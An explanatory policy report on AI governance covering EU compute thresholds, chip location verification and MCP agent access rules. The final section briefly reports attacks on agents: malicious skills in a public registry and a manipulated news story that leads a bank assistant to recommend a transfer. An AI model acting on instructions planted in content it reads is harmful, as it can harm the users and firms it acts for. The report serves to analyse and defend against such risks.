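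Extra thinking doesn't always help this much. Ord notes that it works best on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many methods reach a plateau where more computation stops helping. But developers were raising those plateaus quickly.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The Commission counts the computation that adjusts the model during this stage, though not the computation used to train a separate model to score its attempts. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for ordinary training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning can take very little data and computation. Two models with the same total training computation could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

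Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, leaves an even larger gap. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 in total. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's official total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, because the Commission's guidelines leave out the training of the stronger model.

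Companies that modify someone else's model rarely cross a threshold either. Under the guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

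### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold accept much of this criticism. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a similar example, where repeated attempts at an answer replace 99% of the training computation, but still describes thresholds as a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" and prefers it for now because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

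Ord points out that if the threshold also counted computation spent on answering, whether a model crossed it would depend partly on how people used it, which a developer can't know in advance. This would bring back part of the problem with the 2021 draft. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this would be more complicated and harder to apply.

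The Act already has ways to correct the count. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence. It can't avoid the duties by showing that it has made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission regards safety measures as part of complying with them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include parameters, data, training computation, test results, the model's autonomy, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A powerful distilled model could meet several of these.

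Designation is slower than a threshold, however. A company whose model falls below the 10^25 threshold has no duty under it to notify the Commission, so officials or scientists have to notice the model themselves. The extra duties begin only once the Commission has told the company of its decision. Designation also takes expert staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found planned staffing inadequate at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

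In principle, the Commission can easily change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. But the threshold was still 10^25 in the version of *Article 51* that the Commission published with amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission has been quicker to change its non-binding guidelines. In 2025, within about three months of opening a consultation, it raised to 10^23 the figure it uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

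### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendments, which the EU calls the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
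| Transparency, such as disclosing chatbots | Since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 |

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but must still obey the Act.

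Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. It says it will try technical discussions with companies first. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

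Implementation of the older part of the law, which is based on intended use, fell behind schedule. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, companies knew what results the law required but had no agreed way to demonstrate them. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

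In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a financial regulation campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that the wider package amounted to a plan to "deregulate to accelerate", and warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Parliament and the governments accepted the delay but replaced the flexible date with fixed ones, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun.

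Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. By then, more than six years will have passed since the Commission's first draft without the rules applying to credit-scoring systems.

### California's threshold

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which still uses a compute threshold. It took effect in January 2026.

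| | EU AI Act | SB 53, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company size | Not part of the threshold | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | No power to designate |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
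| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. California counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but neither law counts computation used to generate answers. California's Department of Technology must start advising on the definitions by January 2027. Its advice doesn't change the law, so California's threshold is harder to revise than the EU's.

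California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they published, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a response to a dilemma much like Collingridge's, between acting too early and acting too late. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use, but Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices about how to apply the law to shape the state's approach for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

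### Have the laws changed how developers build models?

Both laws have most clearly affected what companies document, report and publish. Neither law prescribes an architecture, and the EU's publicly known enforcement steps so far have been discussions, questions and requests for information. OpenAI released Astra a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so those powers didn't stop the company from using looped layers in a leading model.

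A threshold could influence design if developers tried to stay below it. The leading companies have little reason to, since giving up most of their training computation would hurt them far more than complying. A smaller company near the threshold has a stronger incentive, and could use distillation or longer reasoning instead of more training computation. But companies already use both methods for commercial reasons, so even a model just under the threshold wouldn't be evidence that the law had influenced its design.

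The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes could affect models more directly. It covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The amending law's examples of safeguards include filters, which a company can add around a finished model. They also include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which change the model itself. The ban has applied only since 2 December, so it is too early to see how companies will respond.

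Another part of the amending law may discourage companies from changing their high-risk systems. A system put on the market before the new duties begin is generally exempt from them. It loses the exemption if the company significantly changes its design, even to make it safer. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to put credit-scoring and exam-marking systems on the market under this exemption.

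## AI chips with built-in checks, and the telephone precedents

The EU's compute threshold relies on companies to report how much computation they use. Some researchers would rather get the evidence from the chips. With the right features, a chip could help prove roughly where it is, which software it is running and how much work it has done. Governments could use these checks now to catch smugglers, and later to verify a treaty limiting AI training. No such treaty exists, but supporters want chipmakers to add the features before one is agreed, because otherwise the world's data centres would already be full of chips without them.

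Smuggling is the immediate concern. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but a tracker is useless once someone finds and removes it.

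### Measuring distance by delay

The leading proposal for checking a chip's location is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or even on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A smuggler can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because the reply would have to travel faster than light. Delaying the reply only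 makes the chip seem farther away.

GPS is more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. GPS signals are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment.

Signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 km per millisecond, compared with 300 km for light in a vacuum, and they rarely take the shortest route. IAPS followed a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart in a straight line. At fibre speed, that trip takes about 55 milliseconds each way. Applying the rule of 300 km per millisecond to this delay gives a maximum distance of about 16,600 km, and a circle with that radius covers more than nine-tenths of the Earth's surface.

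A regulator could get a smaller circle by assuming fibre speed instead, but a cheat with a fast radio or satellite link might beat that limit. With the stricter 300 km rule, IAPS found that honest chips would often reply too slowly to prove they were close enough, perhaps more than half the time. Landmarks therefore must be near the chips, especially when a restricted country is just across a border. The table shows how quickly a chip must reply to rule out a nearby restricted location. The distances in the last two rows come from IAPS.

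| Landmark in | Location to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | About 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | About 600 km | 4 milliseconds |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | About 100 km | 0.7 milliseconds |

Several landmarks together can narrow the area further. But even the best systems are accurate only to about 20 miles, so they can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

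### Signed reports and usage limits

Timing a reply helps locate a chip only if the reply comes from that chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Attestation, a chip's signed report of its own state, is meant to prevent this.

During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key inside the chip and records the matching public key. Whenever the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its basic software. A verifier then sends a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The method proves which software the chip loaded, but not that the software is free of flaws. It also fails for any chip whose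 secret key an attacker extracts.

Cloud customers have their own reason to want attestation. Before sending confidential data to a rented machine, they want proof that nobody has tampered with its software. Nvidia offered a form of attestation for this purpose on its H100 chips.

Metering would go further by using a protected counter to record how many operations a chip performs. A licensing system could then make the chip slow down or stop when it reached a limit, until its owner installed a new licence signed by a regulator. If each licence allowed 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 40% of its top speed would use one up in about 29 days, and a company would need 10,000 licences to train a model at the EU's threshold. The regulator could see how much computation the company had licensed without seeing its data or its model.

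However, the count alone wouldn't show whether the company was training one large model, training a hundred small ones or answering customers' questions. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know which chips had worked together and on what.

### What exists and what needs new chips

| Check | What it needs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Software and landmark servers, probably no new hardware | In early use |
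| Attestation | A protected key inside the chip | Built into some recent chips |
| Metering and licensing | A counter and licence check that owners can't bypass | Mostly proposals for AI chips |

Intel has already sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Some versions of licensing for AI chips could work through software updates to existing chips. But a government evading a treaty would have a reason to attack the licence check, unlike a customer who wants an extra feature. IAPS thinks treaty verification would require hardware and software that engineers can prove secure, which would probably mean new chips.

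New chips take time to design and spread. Nvidia has introduced a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years: Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Each takes several years to develop, so a hardware feature requested today might miss the next generation. Cloud companies typically expect their servers to last five or six years.

The industry's growth shortens the wait. If the total power of installed AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would make up at most an eighth of that power after three years. But that eighth would be as powerful as all the AI chips in use when the feature was introduced. Anyone planning a secret training run would look for those chips.

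### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on the most powerful AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or periodic site visits, and the department would decide which to accept. The bill is therefore closer to a performance standard than a design standard. Rehman thinks a year is too long and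 objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random, so an owner with advance warning could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says the company told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. American carmakers had raised a similar doubt about the feasibility of exhaust controls in 1964 and soon dropped it.

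The bill was not yet law as of 3 December 2026, but senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

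### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has started checking the locations of its chips without waiting for Congress. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had urged chip designers to add software that lets owners prove their chips aren't in China. Later that year, Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence. It uses data from servers and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

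On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, audits them. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the estimated number smuggled to China in two years.

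Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older chips can't provide the same proof. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

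Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who was using a chip. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet while the chip stays where it should be. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats checks on a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. The Commerce Department has addressed rentals with separate rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying those rules worldwide.

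CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Georgetown University, September 2026) finds that signal-delay checks, backed by physical inspections, would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that people have paid too little attention to their weaknesses. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", whereas IAPS estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

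### China's back-door objection

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls from American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning against building such features.

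China also wants to replace American chips with its own, so its regulator had a reason to exaggerate the danger. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even permission to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 didn't seem to weaken that effort. But customers elsewhere might share the worry, and CSIS asks whether such features would damage global trust in American technology. The objection is that access built for a legitimate authority will eventually be used by somebody else too, and it has been tested twice in telephone networks.

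### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip, designed by the National Security Agency, that would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both parts, recover the key and listen to the call. This was an early control, since few people owned encrypted phones at the time, and it prescribed a particular design.

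In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the system that let users keep the chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from recovering the key. This defeated the chip's main purpose, though it didn't expose calls to eavesdroppers. Many people already disliked the chip. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of respondents opposed it once they had heard what it did. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. Few people outside the government bought one, and within a few years the administration had given up on the chip.

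Clipper was easy to abandon because hardly anyone had adopted it, so it isn't evidence of whether built-in access becomes a lasting weakness. It does illustrate the risk of settling on a design before outsiders have examined it, since Blaze found the flaw after the government had made Clipper a federal standard.

### CALEA and Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of October 1994 had a much larger effect. Digital switches and new services were making traditional wiretaps harder, so Congress required telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police with legal authority. Like the Chip Security Act, the law required a result but did not let police dictate how to build the equipment.

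CALEA came late in the life of the telephone network, and much of the cost was in modifying equipment that companies had already installed. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse them for changes to equipment from before 1995. Companies originally had until October 1998 to comply, but regulators extended the deadline to 2000 because the technical standards were late. Manufacturers had to add interception functions to whatever switches they sold to American carriers, though the law didn't determine which kind of switch came to dominate the market. In 2005 regulators extended the law's requirements to broadband and to internet calling services that connect to the telephone network.

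The clearest misuse of such functions happened in Greece, where CALEA didn't apply but the switches contained similar software. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated it at Vodafone Greece and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

In 2024 U.S. officials found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which could help a foreign intelligence service work out whom the United States was watching.

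CALEA explains only part of the breach. The hackers exploited known flaws in ordinary network equipment, and telephone companies would have held call records even without the law. But the law required companies to maintain interception systems, which gave the hackers another target. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also obliged companies to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November. Congress has kept the interception duty itself for more than thirty years.

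### How much a location check exposes

Supporters of chip checks have a good reply to the telephone cases. An interception system gives access to what people say, while a location check handles only a chip's identity, a random number and a time. According to Transformer, the method reveals neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. An intruder who took over the landmark servers might learn roughly where thousands of valuable chips were, or falsify the results, but couldn't use the timing messages to read a company's data. A metering system that only counted operations would expose a little more, since the totals could reveal when a company was training a large model.

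Mobile networks already run a similar check. IAPS notes that they can compare a phone's identity number with a list of stolen handsets and block the phone if it matches, without needing to listen to any calls.

The reply is much weaker for checks that can switch a chip off, because limiting what the system reveals doesn't reduce the danger of misuse or failure. If chips stopped working without a valid licence, whoever controlled the licences would have power over every data centre that used the chips. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue false licences, and a failure in the licensing system could shut down honest customers.

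The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. It doesn't ban such mechanisms, and a later law could require one that uses the same keys and servers. IAPS itself lists disabling chips whose location nobody can verify as a possible use of the system, and CALEA spread from telephones to the internet in 11 years. The Chinese regulator's fear about what American chips might do in future therefore has some basis, even though nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch.

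Some of these risks are avoidable. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The government could also publish the full design before requiring it, so that researchers could find flaws like Clipper's while they were still easy to fix. Vermeer advises caution about governing AI the way the government governed encryption, but finds that governments have much more success controlling physical things than information. Chips are physical, so they are a more promising target for control than the encryption methods the government tried to contain in the 1990s.

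### Data centres and chipmakers that would benefit

Export rules have already changed chip designs. In 2022, the United States limited the performance of chips exported to China and the speed of connections between them. Nvidia made slower versions for China, then designed the H20 after the government tightened the limits. Location checks would affect chip design less because they work mainly through software.

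These checks would suit some data centres better than others. A large site in a big city probably has a fast connection to a nearby landmark, while a remote one may reply too slowly even if its owner is honest. A military or research centre that stays offline for security can't reply at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that on-site audits would protect such places, but audits cost more per chip at small sites. If a visit cost $20,000, it would add $1 per chip at a site with 20,000 chips and $200 per chip at a site with 100.

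Another method also works better for large groups of chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check that their neighbours are still there, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The method would not work for a chip on its own, because it has no neighbours to check.

These advantages would probably reinforce the existing trend towards large data centres. Companies already put thousands of chips together because training a large model requires fast connections between them. The bill also creates some pressure in the other direction, because it covers only chips above certain performance levels. A buyer who wanted to avoid the checks could use a larger number of weaker chips, though this would be slower and use more electricity.

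The effect on chipmakers could be larger. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia already has working software and gives it away. A smaller American rival would have to develop its own and spread the cost over far fewer chips. CSET's proposed trial period makes sense while nobody knows which method works best, but Nvidia's could be the most widely used by the time BIS chooses one. Landmark servers that worked with every company's chips would reduce that advantage. Chinese makers such as Huawei might also gain customers, since they could promise chips without American checks.

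Mistakes in some parts of the system are easier to fix than in others. IAPS expects that operators will have to revise any map of landmarks as internet routes change, which they can do without modifying the chips. Software on the chip is also fairly easy to update. But if the flaw is in the circuitry that protects a chip's secret key, an update may not fix it, and the weakness could last until the owner replaces the chip.

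## AI agents: connection standards adopted before identity and access rules

Supporters of chip checks want them built before a treaty needs them, but a standard for connecting AI agents to other software came before rules about who may use those connections. An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by changing a file or placing an order. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to such software, and it spread across the industry within two years. The access rules that came later are still optional, and agents have no settled way to prove whom they are acting for.

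### How a model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software must give it a list of available actions, carry out the ones it selects and return the results. MCP standardises this exchange. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP *server*, a program that offers a list of tools. The AI application contains a *client*, which fetches the list and gives it to the model.

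Suppose a user asks the model to find a free hour on Thursday. The model finds a calendar tool in the list and writes a request that names the tool and the date. The client sends the request to the server, which searches the calendar, and the model reads the result as more text. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described the first working version at its launch, when the servers were programs running on the user's own computer.

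The Model Context Protocol (MCP) saves developers a lot of work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Ten AI applications and 50 services could need 500 connectors, one for each pair. With a shared standard, they need ten clients and 50 servers. Adoption also encourages more adoption, because each new server makes every client more useful and each new client gives companies another reason to build servers.

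### Access rules, one version at a time

The first Model Context Protocol specification (2024) left authentication (checking who is calling) and authorization (checking what they may do) out of the core and let developers arrange their own. That was defensible for a program on the user's own computer, but the specification also allowed servers reached over the internet, where a missing check matters much more.

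The first access rules came four months later. Model Context Protocol (2025) based them on OAuth, a method that lets people connect one online account to another without sharing a password. When a client doesn't have permission, the server rejects its request and tells it which sign-in service to use. The client opens that service in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves access. The service then gives the client a token, which is a string of characters. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the server checks that it is valid and covers the action.

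The same revision let servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, so an application could ask the user before running a destructive one. But each server provides its own labels, so they help only if they are accurate.

| Revision | Main change to access rules | Use at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core | A few experimental servers |
| March 2025 | Optional authorization through OAuth | No comparable figure |
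| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, so that other servers can't use it | No comparable figure |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself by a web address | 97 million downloads a month and 10,000 active servers (December) |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which sign-in service answered, if the answer names one | Nearly 500 million downloads a month |

The December figures come from Model Context Protocol (2025) and the July figure from Model Context Protocol (2026). Both sources count downloads of the toolkits developers use to build clients and servers. Automated systems may download the same toolkit many times, so the numbers are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

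The first access rules came early in the standard's adoption, before most of the servers existed. But developers could ignore them, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization as optional.

Authorization in the Model Context Protocol also "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", as its maintainers wrote in their August 2026 roadmap. But more and more requests come from agents working for someone who isn't there, or from agents that have started other agents and should give them narrower permissions than their own. Since July 2026, the protocol has recommended that clients state their name and version with every request, but a client can enter anything in that field.

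The maintainers had known about this gap for some time. Proposals for stronger credentials were already under review in March 2026, when the Model Context Protocol roadmap left deeper security work to volunteers. That work became a priority in August.

### Open servers and unknown publishers

In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers reachable from the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. The sample probably overstates the problem, because Knostic was searching for servers that respond to unauthenticated requests. Listing a server's tools without a login is also less serious than running them.

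Later that year Astrix examined the code of more than 5,000 open-source servers. About 88% needed a credential, but 53% relied on long-lived keys that a user pastes in, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A pasted key often lets an agent do everything its owner can, and it works until somebody cancels it. The maintainers still listed pasted keys as a problem in August 2026.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email, calendars and messages, became popular very quickly in January 2026. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, a policy essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that users gave it full access to their computers and that researchers found critical flaws within days.

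Users could extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public registry. Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then in the registry and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Nguyen gives a lower figure of over 230. Koi traced 335 of its 341 to a single campaign. Publishing a skill required little more than a week-old account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so it was hard to hold anyone responsible. Most skills weren't MCP servers, so the episode is evidence about agents in general rather than about MCP.

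Moltbook, a social network for agents that appeared at the same time, had an even more basic identity problem. It couldn't tell whether a post came from an agent or from a person pretending to be one, so nobody could say how much of the activity was autonomous. Nguyen describes more than 1.5 million agents interacting there autonomously. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each.

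### Building the infrastructure first

A year before OpenClaw, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed building shared systems around agents to prepare for more advanced agents. It compared these systems to HTTPS, which the web came to depend on, and described three functions for them.

The first is attribution, which links an action to a particular agent and to the person or company responsible for it. The second is shaping how agents interact, for example by giving them separate channels into a website or reliable ways to make agreements. The third is detecting and remedying harmful actions, which could include reporting incidents and reversing transactions.

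A purchase shows how the functions fit together. Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy a printer for no more than £200.

1. Maria's bank, which has already checked her identity, signs a digital credential for the agent. It contains the agent's public key, a reference number, the £200 limit and an expiry time, but not Maria's name.
2. The agent finds a printer for £180, signs the order with its secret key and sends the order and the credential to the shop.
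3. The shop checks both signatures, the price and the expiry time. It also asks the bank whether Maria has cancelled the credential.
4. If there is a dispute, the shop gives the bank the reference number, and the bank can identify Maria.

If the agent tried to order ten printers at once, the shop would refuse because £1,800 is over the limit. But if it ordered one printer from each of ten shops, each order would look acceptable on its own. Somebody has to keep a running total, and in this example only the bank can. The agent could also pass on part of its authority, for example by giving a credential worth £15 to another agent that arranges delivery.

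In September 2025, Google and a group of payment companies published a protocol in which a user signs a mandate stating what an agent may buy. This control came early, since agents still did very little of the world's shopping.

Such a credential shows that the agent had permission but doesn't show whether it used good judgment. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a bank's assistant that can only draft emails for a manager to review. A manipulated news story leads it to recommend a transfer to a client, and the busy manager sends the draft. The assistant never exceeds its permissions. Kumar and Jha argue that the bank needs a rule its software can check, such as one that lets news stories inform a summary but not produce recommendations. They also find that each team builds its own audit records and policy language, so one team's oversight tools rarely work with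 another's.

Remedies are the least developed part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. MCP's July release standardised labels that let an operator follow one request through several systems, which helps an investigator reconstruct what happened but doesn't reverse any harm.

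Serious government work on agent identity began only in 2026. In February NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions. It listed MCP and OAuth, which companies had already adopted, among the standards it might use. NIST also started a wider initiative on agent standards that month. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. MCP's maintainers plan to coordinate with two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, according to a Model Context Protocol post on the new roadmap.

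### Privacy, gatekeepers and premature standards

An agent with a permanent identity could make its owner easy to track across sites. If Maria's agent shops for her, her bank could avoid this by issuing a new reference number for each purchase. Shops then couldn't link her orders, but the bank still could.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent's owner only when there is a reason to, without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places a distinctive passage where the agent will read it. The company running the model then searches its records for the passage to identify the customer. In tests on real agents, simple word markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. Markers based on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and an agent that filtered them out did its task worse.

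This is a good but limited answer to the demand for universal registration. It requires a company to keep searchable records of what its customers' agents read, which creates its own privacy risk. It also can't trace somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

Others worry about who would control access. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. The foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its board decides how to spend its money, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction.

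MCP's method of identifying clients is fairly open, since any developer who can put a file on a website can use the file's address as an identity. But the address doesn't prove that a responsible person is behind the agent. A shop may want a bank or a large technology company to vouch for the agent, and small developers could be shut out if shops trust only a few companies to do this.

The third objection is that nobody yet understands agents well enough to write lasting rules for them. In Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius praises the community's focus on "not designing ahead of need". MCP's history partly supports the objection. One early method had clients register themselves automatically with each sign-in service. Many services didn't allow it, so developers had to build complicated workarounds, and the maintainers deprecated the method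 in July 2026. They had already removed a feature for bundling requests only three months after adding it.

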